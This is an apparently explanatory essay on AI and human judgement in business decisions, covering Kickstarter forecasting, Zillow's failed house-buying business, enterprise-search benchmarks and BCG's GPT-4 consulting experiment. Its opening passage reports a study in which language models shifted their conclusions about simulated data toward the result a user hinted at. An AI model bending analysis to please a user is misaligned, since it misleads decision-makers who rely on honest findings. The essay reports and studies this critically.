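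A model may also be less consistent at work than in a tournament with one neutral prompt. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) had 14 language models analyse simulated data on hospital mergers, in which the true effects were known. They then added hints about which result the user wanted, without changing the data. The models that were most accurate under neutral conditions often shifted their conclusions most. The best model in a neutral test may therefore not be the safest choice when a manager reveals which venture they would like to fund.

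### Private information and harder strategic problems

Everyone in the tournament had the same summaries, so nobody could use private information, such as knowing that a team already had 20,000 people on a waiting list. The instructions for the summaries also ruled out any description of colours, layout or graphic design. A person who is good at spotting an attractive product from its photographs could not use that skill, although some of the models might have been good at this too.

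Csaszar and colleagues also present arguments against AI foresight from Felin, Zenger and other strategy scholars. These critics argue that the most valuable strategies come from new theories about cause and effect, which a system trained on existing text may struggle to produce. They also point out that some business uncertainty has no known probabilities, and that much of what experienced managers know comes from practice and has never been written down. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their results don't refute these arguments, because Kickstarter may not test them. The projects came in a standard format, results arrived within weeks, and the forecasters couldn't affect them.

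*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, similarly divides strategic work into levels. The lowest is forecasting what will happen if things continue as they are, and the highest is devising a new model of how a business could succeed. The paper describes AI as particularly powerful at the lowest level, where the Kickstarter task belongs.

Forecasting is harder when competitors respond to a decision. *Not Yet* (2026) compared people with language models in Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited resources among several contests without knowing how their opponents will divide theirs. The people did better than the models, though they hardly adapted their strategies when language models joined the pool of opponents.

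### Ranking projects and finding rare winners

A ranking doesn't show whether even the top project is worth backing. One of the two projects had to win each comparison, but an investor often has to decide about a single proposal. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found a large difference in accuracy between these kinds of question. GPT-5.4 picked the method behind a future scientific advance from four options 79% of the time. It was right only 49% of the time when predicting whether an advance would happen by a certain date, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%.

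The tournament is also a poor test of finding rare events. Two big winners among 30 projects is a short search compared with the thousands of companies that an investor might consider. VCBench, a set of 4,500 anonymous founder profiles, is closer to that problem. According to *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 had a precision of 59.0% at picking the founders who went on to succeed, and an F0.5 score of 16.2%. F0.5 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

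F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R).

If both figures come from the same set of answers, GPT-5 had a recall of about 4%, meaning it missed about 24 of every 25 successful founders. Yet it was among the best forecasters in the Kickstarter tournament, with a correlation of 0.71. An investor might not have found more of the successful founders from the same profiles. But a firm that used GPT-5 this way to decide which founders to meet would turn away nearly all the successful ones, and would seldom learn that they had succeeded.

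## Zillow's house-buying business, 2018–2021

Zillow, an American property website, risked money on its forecasts, unlike the participants in the Kickstarter tournament, who did not have to invest in the projects they ranked highest. In 2018 it began buying houses directly from their owners, using predictive models and a staff of pricing analysts to decide what to pay. It planned to repair each house and resell it within months. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business, Zillow Offers, after paying more for thousands of houses than it expected to resell them for.

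According to former employees, managers chose to bid higher than the algorithm suggested, and analysts who thought the offers were too high could not lower them. The closure is therefore not a clear case of an algorithm that needed more human judgement.

Much of the inside account comes from a lawsuit that Jeremy Jaeger, an investor, brought against Zillow on behalf of its shareholders. His *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) relies on five anonymous former employees and on reports in the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and Business Insider. Zillow is contesting the case, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date of September 2027, so the allegations are still untested.

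### How Zillow set a price

Zillow started with the Zestimate, its automated estimate of a house's current value. An owner who liked the figure could ask for an offer. To set the initial offer, a pricing expert adjusted the estimate, and computer models predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. If the owner was still interested, Zillow sent a team to inspect the house and deducted the cost of repairs. The owner could then choose a closing date between 7 and 90 days away.

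Models did most of the forecasting, while staff corrected the estimate of current value and judged the condition of the house. A former analyst told Jaeger's lawyers that he entered the details of each house in a pricing spreadsheet, and that a machine-learning model then produced the adjusted offer, which he described as final.

In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial cash offer in some markets. *Zillow's Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (Claims Journal, 2021) put the number of eligible properties at more than 500,000. According to the allegations set out in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022), this removed the pricing expert from the initial offer, though an inspector still visited before Zillow paid. In June, Zillow rebuilt the Zestimate as a neural network, a type of model that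 learns how prices relate to a house's features, its location and the state of the market. These 2021 models were predictive models and did not use language models.

Zillow hoped to earn its money from fees and related services such as mortgages, rather than from rising house prices. It aimed for a return of between −2% and +2% on each house before interest, which left little room for error in forecasts made months ahead.

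### Why sellers accept the wrong offers

Owners know things about their houses that are missing from a model's data, such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbour, and they can ask an estate agent for a second opinion. They are therefore more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low, so the buyer ends up with too many houses it has overvalued, a problem economists call adverse selection. The sandwich chain's branch manager had private information that could help the firm, but here the seller has the private information.

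An invented example shows the effect. Suppose 300 houses are each worth $400,000, and a firm's model undervalues 100 of them by $20,000, values 100 correctly and overvalues 100 by $20,000. The firm offers each owner the model's estimate. If owners accept 10% of the low offers, 30% of the correct ones and 60% of the high ones, the firm buys 10 + 30 + 60 = 100 houses. It saves $20,000 on each of 10 houses and overpays by $20,000 on each of 60, a net overpayment of $1 million. That averages $10,000 a house, or 2.5% of the value, even though the model's average error across all 300 houses is zero.

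Suppose the firm wants more houses and adds $16,000, or 4% of the value, to every offer. Acceptance rises to 25%, 55% and 80%.

| Invented example | Original offers | Every offer raised by $16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Houses bought, out of 300 | 100 | 160 |
| Average overpayment | $10,000 | $22,875 |
| Total overpayment | $1 million | $3.66 million |

The higher offers bring in 60% more houses but more than triple the overpayment. If house prices rose by $16,000 before the firm resold the houses, the total would fall to $1.1 million, so whether the higher offers are wise depends on the forecast.

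Zillow's public evidence of accuracy was weak for the same reason. In early 2021 its executives said that when owners turned down Zillow's offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price was within 1% of that offer. If the firm in the example ran this check on the 200 owners who refused the original offers, it would find that its offers averaged $5,000, or 1.25%, below the value of those houses. The offers would look accurate and even slightly cautious, although the firm was overpaying by 2.5% on the houses it bought. Zillow also had resale results for the houses it bought, but in early 2021 these looked excellent because prices were rising fast.

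Errors about individual houses partly cancel out over thousands of purchases, but an error about the whole market affects every house in the same direction. Zillow sold its houses for about $387,000 on average in the third quarter of 2021, based on its revenue and the number sold. At that price, the 9,680 houses it bought that quarter were worth about $3.7 billion, and each percentage point of error in the market forecast would have cost it about $37 million. The same error on the 1,856 houses it bought in the first quarter would have cost about $7 million.

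### From too few houses to too many

At the start of 2021, Zillow's offers were too low. Its return per house was 6.7% in the last quarter of 2020 and 5.5% in the first quarter of 2021, above the intended maximum of 2%, because prices were rising faster than the models had allowed for. Owners had less reason to accept the offers, and Zillow fell behind its purchase target for the year. It had bought fewer than 2,000 houses in three months, while its longer-term goal was 5,000 a month.

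According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the complaint, a senior vice-president declared a "code red" at a meeting that spring. Zillow was also falling behind Opendoor, its largest rival, and started Project Ketchup, a drive to buy more houses. Purchases doubled to 3,805 in the second quarter and rose to 9,680 in the third.

Zillow couldn't resell its houses fast enough. Michigan Public (2021) reported that it sold only 3,032 in the third quarter, so its stock grew by more than 6,600. Repairs were part of the problem. Former employees say that Zillow cut contractors' rates by about 20% and asked for smaller jobs, and that many contractors stopped taking the work. One contractor told Business Insider that Redfin, another rival, paid $2.25 a foot for painting while Zillow paid $1.35. One Zillow employee said that keeping a house cost the company about $225 a day, so a five-week delay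 would cost about 2% of the average house's price. Delays also meant that Zillow's price forecasts had to stay accurate for longer.

On 17 October, Bloomberg reported that Zillow would make no new offers for the rest of the year. The company confirmed this the next day and blamed a backlog of renovations. By the end of the month, analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, had calculated that Zillow was asking less for 66% of its houses than it had paid. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that news emerged on 1 November that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 houses to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion.

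A day later, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce, and that it had reduced the stated value of its houses by $304 million. It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had agreed to buy but did not yet own. It bought another 8,594 houses by the end of the year. The fourth-quarter losses on houses were lower than expected, but The Real Deal's *Zillow reports 880m loss on failed home flipping business* (2022) put the average loss at about $25,000 per house sold, before interest.

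### Add-ons the analysts could not remove

Zillow raised its offers during Project Ketchup partly through automatic additions to the price. A former data scientist estimated that the first addition, around the end of May, raised offers by about 4% on average, and that the total was 7% to 8% by July. The former analyst described an addition called the Offer Calibration System, which appeared in his spreadsheet as a value he couldn't change, although he could change others. He once priced a house at $800,000 and saw the system add $75,000. He recalled additions on about 10% of offers at first, almost half by the summer and 90% by September.

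It isn't clear whether the higher offers came from people overriding an algorithm or an algorithm overriding people. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarized allegations that purchasing managers raised the algorithm's price by as much as 7%. The analyst, however, thought the machine-learning team had added the amounts to reflect the prices it expected in 60 to 90 days. Both accounts could be true if managers asked for higher offers and engineers supplied a forecast that justified them. In either case, the analysts no longer controlled the final price.

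The analyst complained to his manager that the additions were distorting his valuations, and colleagues raised the same problem with the machine-learning team on an internal message channel. The team insisted that the system was working as it should. When the data scientist asked his superior whether Zillow was worried about overpaying, he was told that the company had a greater appetite for risk.

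The purchase target made such warnings easier to dismiss. A dashboard compared purchases with the target every day, but Zillow could only see how much it had overpaid for a house when it tried to resell it months later. In June, a manager could see that the additions were bringing in more houses, while an analyst who thought they were too large could offer only an opinion. Better evidence came after Zillow had agreed to buy thousands more houses.

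### Three explanations for the loss

Zillow blames a turn in the market. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear its appeal on a procedural question, the company writes that it made adjustments while prices were soaring to avoid offering too little, and that these overshot when price growth slowed dramatically in the summer of 2021. This explanation is plausible as far as it goes, but it doesn't put the whole blame on the model. The adjustments were part of the error, and somebody had to decide their size and when to withdraw them.

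Jaeger argues that management knowingly bid too much to meet its targets. The size of the additions to Zillow's offers gives this some support. With a return of 5.5% in the first quarter, Zillow could have raised its offers by 4% and still earned about 1.5%, which was within its intended range. Raising them by 7% to 8% would have reduced the return to about −2%, the bottom of the range, even if prices had kept rising as fast as before. This calculation is rough because the 5.5% came from houses Zillow had bought months earlier. It suggests that the first increase was a reasonable correction and that the later ones left almost no protection against a slowdown, but it doesn't show that managers knew they were overpaying.

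The business may also have been unable to withstand ordinary forecast error. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports management's explanation that prices were too hard to forecast six months or more ahead and that the business needed too much capital. Zillow's good quarters are better evidence for this than its bad one. Its return was 3.5 to 4.7 percentage points above the intended maximum in the two quarters before Project Ketchup, and 5.8% in the second quarter of 2021. Forecasts that were this far out in Zillow's favour could presumably be as far out against it, and a plan that allowed for 2% either way would not survive many such errors.

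These explanations fit together fairly well. The narrow margin left the business vulnerable to the slowdown. The decision to bid high probably made the loss much larger, because it raised the price of each house and left Zillow owning many more houses when growth slowed. The write-down of $304 million is about 8% of the estimated value of the third quarter's purchases, close to the size of the alleged additions. But the slowdown would also have reduced the value of those houses, so we can't tell from this match how much of the loss came from each cause.

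Comparing Zillow with Opendoor and Offerpad, which were buying in the same market, would help show whether the slowdown was visible early enough to act on. It was visible in time if these rivals lowered their offers or bought fewer houses as growth slowed, while Zillow kept adding to its prices. The comparison would have to cover similar houses in the same cities and weeks, since a rival could also buy less because Zillow had outbid it.

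### Whether the analysts would have prevented it

The best evidence for the analysts comes from reviews of houses that hadn't sold after 60 or 90 days. The former analyst did some of these reviews and always concluded that the house would have sold at his price. But he already knew that it hadn't sold at the higher price, and Zillow judged him partly on the accuracy of his valuations. The reviews also left out houses that sold quickly despite the addition, where his lower price might have lost Zillow a good purchase.

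In the months before Project Ketchup, Zillow was underestimating the growth in prices. Pricing experts were already adjusting the estimates, but their adjustments had not corrected the problem. Their caution would have been very valuable in the summer, but the same caution may have made the offers too low in the spring.

Testing whether the analysts improved on the model would require the model's estimate, the analyst's price, the amount added to it and the eventual sale price for every house, including those whose owners refused the offer. Even these records would not show which owners would have accepted a lower offer. Zillow could have tested that by letting analysts change the final price on a random selection of houses, but the randomised evidence on overrides comes from retailers.

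The general level of the offers may also have mattered more than the analysts' skill at valuing individual houses. Without the additions to the offers, more owners would have refused, and Zillow would have owned fewer houses when price growth slowed. Its loss would have been smaller even if the analysts were no better than the model at valuing individual houses.

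## Searching a company's own records: DRBench and HERB

Zillow's analysts raised doubts about its prices on an internal message channel. If an executive had asked an AI system in the summer of 2021 whether the company was bidding too much, a good answer would have required finding those messages among everything else the staff had written.

The benchmarks *DRBench* (2025) and HERB test this kind of search on simulated companies. Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe HERB in *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*. The best system on DRBench reported 42% of the findings it should have, and the best agent on HERB scored 33 out of 100. Newer models do much better when the answer is explicit in the records, but they still struggle when records contradict each other or the obvious record is the wrong one.

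### How a search can lose an email

In an invented example, a retailer is deciding whether to renew a supplier's contract, and its buyer asks the company's AI assistant, "Is there any reason not to renew with Harlow?" The best reason is at the end of a long email thread about Harlow, where someone in accounts told the purchasing director, "Two of their hauliers haven't had a penny since March." A real email like this could get lost at any of six steps.

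The first is access rights. The assistant should search only what the buyer is allowed to read, so if the email is in the director's mailbox, the buyer gets an answer that doesn't take it into account. *WinSyn* (2026), a test of company search, imitates this restriction by limiting an agent to the emails visible for each question.

Next, the system splits long documents into passages, often a few hundred words long, so Harlow's name may end up in one passage and the unpaid hauliers in another. Chat has the same problem, because a reply such as "same here, nothing since March" means little without the message before it.

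The system then matches passages to the question. Keyword search looks for shared words. Vector search turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, which are close together if the meanings are similar, so it should be better at connecting "reason not to renew" with unpaid hauliers. However, keyword search did better in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026), which tested both methods on about 500,000 documents from a simulated technology company. It found 68% of the documents needed, compared with 46% for vector search. It was ahead even on questions written to share few words with the documents, by 43% to 25%. The team, most of whom work for the search company Onyx, suggest that this is because vector models are trained on public text, which contains few of the codenames and acronyms that companies use internally.

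The system then ranks the documents and passes only the top results, say ten, to the language model. Harlow invoices and delivery notes that rank above the email can push it out of the top ten. When Sun and colleagues enlarged their collection from 5,000 documents to the full set, both methods found fewer of the needed documents in their top ten.

Even if the passage reaches the language model, the model may fail to use it or give it too little weight, and rely instead on an old credit check that describes Harlow as sound.

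Finally, an agent that can search repeatedly has to decide when to stop. If its first search turns up two years of punctual deliveries, it may conclude that there is no reason not to renew. Longer searches can be slow, though. In Sun and colleagues' test, an agent that explored the files gave the most complete answers but took up to ten minutes on a question that the other methods answered in seconds.

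### Finding all five facts

Most decisions depend on more than one record. Suppose the renewal depends on five facts: the current price, the rate of faulty goods, the deadline for giving notice, a rival's quote and the unpaid hauliers. If the system finds each with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance of finding all five is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

It finds exactly four of the five facts 41% of the time, so the most likely result is an answer with one fact missing. To have a 90% chance of finding all five, it would need to find each one about 98% of the time.

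The chance of a complete answer depends heavily on whether the system misses each fact independently. If all five facts are in one mailbox, the system may find all of them or none, and the chance could be as high as 80%. If the system misses a different fact each time, the chance could be zero.

### DRBench

*DRBench* comes from the software company ServiceNow and several Canadian universities and institutes. It has 100 tasks in ten areas, such as sales, cybersecurity and compliance. In each task, an AI agent receives a company profile, a job role and a broad question, such as how to change a product roadmap to comply with a new standard. The agent has to write a report using the company's files, emails and chat, as well as the web.

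Language models generated the companies, the questions and the facts that a good report should include, and people checked them. The models then hid each internal fact in a file of realistic but irrelevant text, and did the same with distractors, which are plausible facts that don't help to answer the question. There are 1,093 findings, about 11 per task.

To measure recall, a language model judges which of these findings appear in the report. Distractor avoidance is 1 minus the share of distractors that appear. The judge looks only at the first n + 5 claims, where n is the number of findings for the task, so an agent can't get full marks by copying out every file. If a task has 11 findings, a correct finding in seventeenth place doesn't count.

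| System | Access to files | Findings recalled | Distractors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (GPT-5) | Given directly | 42.0% | 96.9% |
| Gemini | Given directly | 40.9% | 96.4% |
| DRBench's own agent, GPT-5 | Given directly | 38.9% | 95.5% |
| Perplexity | Given directly | 34.2% | 96.1% |
| DRBench's own agent, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Given directly | 31.0% | 95.6% |
| DRBench's own agent, GPT-5 | Through the company's applications | 36.5% | 93.2% |
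| DRBench's own agent, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Through the company's applications | 22.6% | 94.9% |
| DRBench's own agent, GPT-4o | Through the company's applications | 13.2% | 95.8% |

An empty report would score 100% for avoiding distractors, so the high scores on that measure are less impressive than they look. The judge's ratings for report quality, which cover depth, coherence and completeness, are more worrying. The GPT-4o agent got 88% for quality despite a recall of 13%, and a manager could easily mistake such a report for a thorough one.

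Comparing the two ways of providing the files helps separate search failures from reading failures. When the agent received the files directly, recall rose from 22.6% to 31.0% with DeepSeek-V3.1, but only from 36.5% to 38.9% with GPT-5. Providing the files directly therefore eliminated few of GPT-5's misses. Not all of the remaining misses were reading failures, however, because some findings were on the web instead of in the files, and none of the agents found those.

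For example, in one failed task, a fictional grocer, Lee's Market, wanted to know how it could use FSMA 204, an American rule on tracing food, to improve food safety and customers' trust. The company's files never mention FSMA 204, so an agent had to notice the gap and look up the rule, which the question named. Instead, agents searched for general phrases such as "food safety best practices", and no agent retrieved the rule. Although the web search worked, the agents failed because they didn't recognise that the files lacked something essential.

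Other answers fail because they omit a detail. In another task about the same grocer, the models had to find that 85% of transactions were linked to loyalty accounts as of the second quarter of 2024. GPT-5 reported the figure with its date, but Llama 3.1 left out the date and scored zero. That scoring is strict but defensible, because a manager needs to know how old a figure is.

These systems date from 2025, and much stronger models have come out since.

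### HERB

HERB simulates a software company with 530 employees, 30 products and 39,190 records, most of them chat messages. Its 815 answerable questions come in four types. Some are about the content of discussions, such as which features a team discussed but never built. Others ask for people, such as everyone who reviewed a planning document, or for customers, such as the one with the most unresolved bugs. The rest ask for links to documents or code. Choubey and colleagues at Salesforce designed the questions first, then generated the records needed to answer them.

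A language model rates answers to the content questions from 1 to 100, while answers to the other types get an F1 score. The best system that searched once and then answered averaged 20.6 across the four types, and these systems scored zero on the customer questions. A GPT-4o agent with extra tools for looking up staff and customers averaged 33.0.

The team also made the search progressively easier, until the model received only the evidence for each question.

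| Model | Searches all records | Searches one product's records | Receives all of that product's records | Receives only the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.4 | 41.9 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.0 | 34.8 | 58.7 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 43.4 | 38.8 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25.3 | 35.3 | 18.2 | 70.1 |

Gemini's main problem was search. It lost 14 points when it had exactly the right evidence, another 9 when it also had the rest of the product's records, and a further 51 when it had to search.

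Llama had much more trouble with long inputs. Its score fell from 70.1 with the evidence alone to 18.2 with a product's full records, which contain about 16 times as much text. It did better when it searched the same records and read only the results, as did GPT-4o by a smaller margin. Giving a model every document therefore isn't a reliable substitute for searching them, although it worked far better for Gemini and DeepSeek.

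When models were given only the relevant evidence, their mistakes were failures of reasoning or reading. For example, to find which customer has the most active bugs, a model has to list all the reported bugs, remove those that engineers have fixed and add back any that customers have reopened. Gemini and DeepSeek counted only the reopened ones, a mistake that better search would not correct. If one customer has six bugs that were never fixed and one that was reopened, while another has two unfixed and three reopened, the first has more active bugs, by seven to five. Counting only reopened bugs would wrongly put the second customer ahead.

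HERB also has 699 questions that its records can't answer. The GPT-4o agent recognised 23% of these, the Gemini agent 64% and an agent using o4-mini only 6%. Allowing the GPT-4o agent up to 20 attempts at each question instead of one raised its average score on answerable questions from 33.0 to 37.3, but it recognised only 19% of the unanswerable ones.

The newest HERB results come from Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Entities*. They built an index with a page for each person, product or project that appears in several documents. Each page lists the names people use for its subject and links to every document that mentions it. This should help when a product changes its name halfway through development, as happens in HERB.

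| Model, on HERB's content questions | Ordinary file search | With the index | Given the right documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.3 | 64.4 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.9 | 50.5 | 72.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a more expensive model than Luna, scored 68.0 with the index and 69.1 when given the right documents. Better search could therefore add only about one point to Sol's score on these questions, but it could add a lot to Luna's.

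We can't measure progress by comparing these scores with those from 2025, because Jeong and colleagues used only the content questions, a collection of 6,365 documents and a different language model as judge. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.7 on the content questions when it had only the evidence, well above Sol's 69.1. Stricter marking is a more likely reason for the gap than a decline in ability.

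### Superseded records

Companies rarely delete the old version of a document when they correct it. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,613 questions built around this problem, using 30 simulated projects whose chats, emails, reports and slides still include the outdated figures.

In one project, a revised memo corrects the number of interviews from 43 to 34 and adds a new row with the value 23, while the project's wiki still has 32. When asked for the value in the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the ten models, answered 34 instead of 23. In another project, the team moved a deadline from 1 September to 2 September. The model gave the current deadline correctly, but when asked for the previous one, it repeated the new date, although the old one was in the records.

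With 50 records to read, Sol correctly answered 78% of questions about plainly stated facts, but only 55% of those about conflicting sources and 56% of those about earlier versions. Increasing the number of records from 10 to 100 raised the share of the needed evidence they contained from 41% to 65%, and Sol's overall accuracy from 53% to 76%. The smallest model tested got slightly worse over the same range, falling from 23.6% to 22.2%.

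Extra records can also make it harder for a model to tell that an answer is missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 87% of the unanswerable questions with 10 records and 75% with 50, perhaps because a larger set is more likely to contain something that resembles an answer. Sol, however, improved from 66% to 72%.

### Facts that no document states

In *Era by Eon*, a harder test from September 2026, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues generated a financial-technology company and asked eight questions whose answers depend on a fact that no document states. The evidence for that fact is elsewhere in the company's systems, and the obvious record points to a wrong answer. The team works for Eon, which develops the benchmark.

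In one question, the agent has to work out what discount the company owes a customer for poor service. The contract record shows 0%. But at the end of a recorded sales call, the salesperson promises five percentage points for every month of the contract in which the customer reports an urgent problem, up to 15. The support system shows urgent reports in four different months. That would make 20 points, so the company owes the maximum of 15%. The agent also has to find that the discount starts in December 2023 and covers ten months. The 12 agents tested, which combined six models with two sets of tools, got all of this right in 10 of 36 attempts.

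The best agent, using Claude Fable 5.1, was right in 18 of its 24 attempts at the eight questions. All six failures were on the same two questions. The 12 agents together answered those two correctly only once in 72 attempts. One was which of several renewal offers a customer signed. Each offer's price had an expiry date, and only one offer was still valid on the day of signing. The other required noticing that an old list of planned engineering work was no longer in use.

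The four strongest agents made fewer searches and other tool calls on these two questions than on any of the others, and they never declined to answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues think the agents may have found a plausible value in the obvious record and stopped, but they can't confirm this because they didn't keep the wrong answers. On a separate set of 27 questions, with every rule written down, the four strongest models answered between 22 and 25 correctly when they could run code. They could clearly do the calculations, so their weakness was in choosing the right record.

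Even these facts left some trace in the company's systems, because it must be possible to work out a benchmark's answers from the records. If the hauliers had mentioned unpaid bills only in an unrecorded phone call, a search could at best report that the records contain nothing about them. The unanswerable questions in HERB and in Lee and colleagues' test measure whether a system reports such a gap, but not whether it can identify whom to ask.

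### Employees have not taken these tests

None of these studies reports how well employees would do the same searches. People checked DRBench's questions and its judge's decisions, but they didn't write their own reports for comparison. Gruenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how well people answer their questions. An employee with an afternoon and a keyword search might turn up fewer of DRBench's findings than GPT-5 did.

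The companies are also synthetic, so nobody has worked in them and learned what the records leave out. The tests therefore can't measure the value of such private information. The records are tidier than real ones in some ways. Sun and colleagues note that their generated chats lack the tangents and misunderstandings of real conversations, which leaves less irrelevant material to discard.

*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem because its 852 tasks are built from real workplace sessions. The best system scored 0.663 on a checked subset of 120 tasks. The score doesn't isolate search, because the tasks cover office work in general, including producing files. Outsiders also can't examine the data because it is confidential.

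### Which gaps need a person

Better search can find a record that uses an unfamiliar name or is filed in the wrong place. On 80 of Sun and colleagues' questions, with a smaller set of documents, GPT-5.5 found 62% of the documents it needed without Jeong and colleagues' index and 76% with it. Its share of correct answers rose from 62% to 74%.

Indexing can't solve the problem of access. An index page that gathered everything about Harlow might reveal the director's email to the buyer, so Jeong and colleagues recommend building separate indexes for different permission levels. The buyer's search will then still miss the email. The retailer could have the purchasing director, who can read the email, check the answer before the renewal.

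A company can partly solve the problem of outdated records by marking which version of a document is in force and which system holds the official figures. Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest writing down facts like these that a new employee learns in the first few weeks, and giving them to the agent. They haven't yet tested how much this would help.

Missing records are harder to detect, because a search can only rank records that exist. Suppose Harlow sends its accounts every April but has sent nothing this year. A buyer who has dealt with Harlow for years may notice, while a search for "Harlow accounts" returns last year's set. Once somebody adds the accounts to a list of expected documents, software can check for them each year. Nobody could have listed the hauliers' phone call in advance, so the buyer would have to ask the person who took it.

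## Interview evidence in a consulting task: the BCG experiment

Interviewing staff can recover knowledge that nobody recorded, and an AI system can then read the interview notes along with the existing records. In 2023, the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ran an experiment with a business case in which consultants needed interview notes to interpret a spreadsheet correctly. GPT-4, then the most capable language model available, tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when it had both the spreadsheet and the notes. Consultants who worked without GPT-4 were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 65.2% for those who used it.

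*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results, which were first released as a working paper in September 2023. Generative AI had then been public for less than a year (Harvard Business School, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026). GPT-4 is now an old model, so its mistakes on this case are only of historical interest, but the way people treated its answers may be less dated.

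### A spreadsheet that needed the interviews

The case concerned Kleding, a fictitious clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. Consultants received financial data on each brand and notes from interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write the chief executive a short note saying which brand to invest in to increase revenue, with reasons and suggested actions.

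Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the case with BCG so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if somebody simply pasted in the instructions, the data and the interviews. The spreadsheet looked sufficient, but a careful reader of the interviews would find details that changed the answer. The researchers don't name the correct brand or quote the decisive remarks, perhaps because BCG uses similar cases to select job applicants.

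Interviews can reverse the conclusion drawn from correct figures. Suppose a drinks company's juice sales grew from $40 million to $50 million last year, while its tea sales grew from $40 million to $44 million. On these figures, juice looks like the better investment. But the head of sales mentions that $9 million of the juice went to one supermarket for a promotion it won't repeat, and the factory manager says he turned away $8 million of tea orders because his machines were full. Juice sales would have grown by 2.5% without the promotion, and tea sales by 30% with enough machines. An analyst who uses the interviews only for quotations to support the spreadsheet will still recommend juice, in a note that appears to draw on both sources.

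GPT-4 got the Kleding case wrong even though the decisive remarks were in the text it received. In its own report on the experiment, BCG says language models have more room for error when they weigh nuanced figures and interviews together than when they generate ideas. It also points out that GPT-4 made its recommendation first and wrote the rationale afterwards. A rationale written in that order can be fluent whichever brand it supports, so its quality is weak evidence that the recommendation is right. Consultants could apparently have got the right answer by prompting GPT-4 to think the problem through, which suggests it was able to use the interviews but did not do so by default.

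### The share of correct answers

The experiment involved 758 consultants, most of them early in their careers, of whom 373 worked on the Kleding case. Everyone first worked without AI on a similar case about which of Kleding's sales channels to develop. For the brand question, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after some training in using it. Without random assignment, weaker consultants might have been keener to use the tool, and their errors would have looked like its effect. Serious participation counted towards annual bonuses, and supervisors heard who had finished in the top 20%.

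| Group | Consultants | Correct brand | Average time | Rating for coherence and persuasiveness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 after training | 125 | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Taken together, 65.2% of consultants in the two GPT-4 groups were right, compared with 84.5% in the group without AI. BCG describes this gap of 19 percentage points as 23% worse performance, measured relative to the group without AI. Even the consultants who had done best on the first case did 17% worse with GPT-4 than without it.

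The consultants who used GPT-4 did much better than its first answer, which the task was designed to make wrong, but they would have done even better without it. This differs from the Kickstarter tournament, where adding a person's scores to the best model's made the forecast worse.

### Missing the evidence and deferring to the model

There are two separate claims here: that GPT-4 missed the evidence in the interviews, and that consultants who had the same interviews, and mostly could have interpreted them correctly, accepted its answer anyway. A better model could make the first claim out of date without affecting the second.

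The random assignment gives a rough measure of how often consultants deferred to GPT-4. Without AI, about 38 of the 244 consultants in the GPT-4 groups would have chosen the wrong brand. With it, 85 did, so GPT-4 led to about 47 extra wrong answers, or about one for every five people who had access to it. The number of people misled could be higher if GPT-4 also helped some who would have been wrong alone.

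The experiment didn't record anyone's own choice of brand before GPT-4 gave its answer, so we can't tell which consultants these were. Nor can we tell how many of them formed a correct view from the interviews and then abandoned it, and how many never read the interviews closely. The consultants who used GPT-4 finished 7 to 11 minutes sooner on average, but that doesn't show they skimmed the interviews, because they could have saved the time by letting it draft the note. An employer would need to know how many consultants were in each group, because more confidence in their own reading would have helped only those who had formed a correct view.

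### Training and warnings

The training lasted about 30 minutes. Consultants learned how to prompt GPT-4 well, saw a worked example and then practised on the case they had just solved. The trainers also showed them how GPT-4 can fail at reasoning and warned them against relying on it heavily for this sort of problem.

The trained group did about 11 points worse than the untrained one. BCG wonders whether the training made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool. That is possible, but the difference is uncertain (p = 0.08), and the true effect of the training could plausibly lie anywhere from 22 points worse to 1 point better. So the experiment doesn't firmly establish that the training did harm, but a half-hour course with an explicit warning is unlikely to have done much good.

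The trained consultants also finished almost five minutes sooner than the untrained ones, and that difference is statistically stronger. The course may have taught people to use GPT-4 efficiently, and that lesson may have affected their behaviour more than the warning did. A course that taught only the warning might have worked better, but nobody tested one.

### How persuasive the wrong answers were

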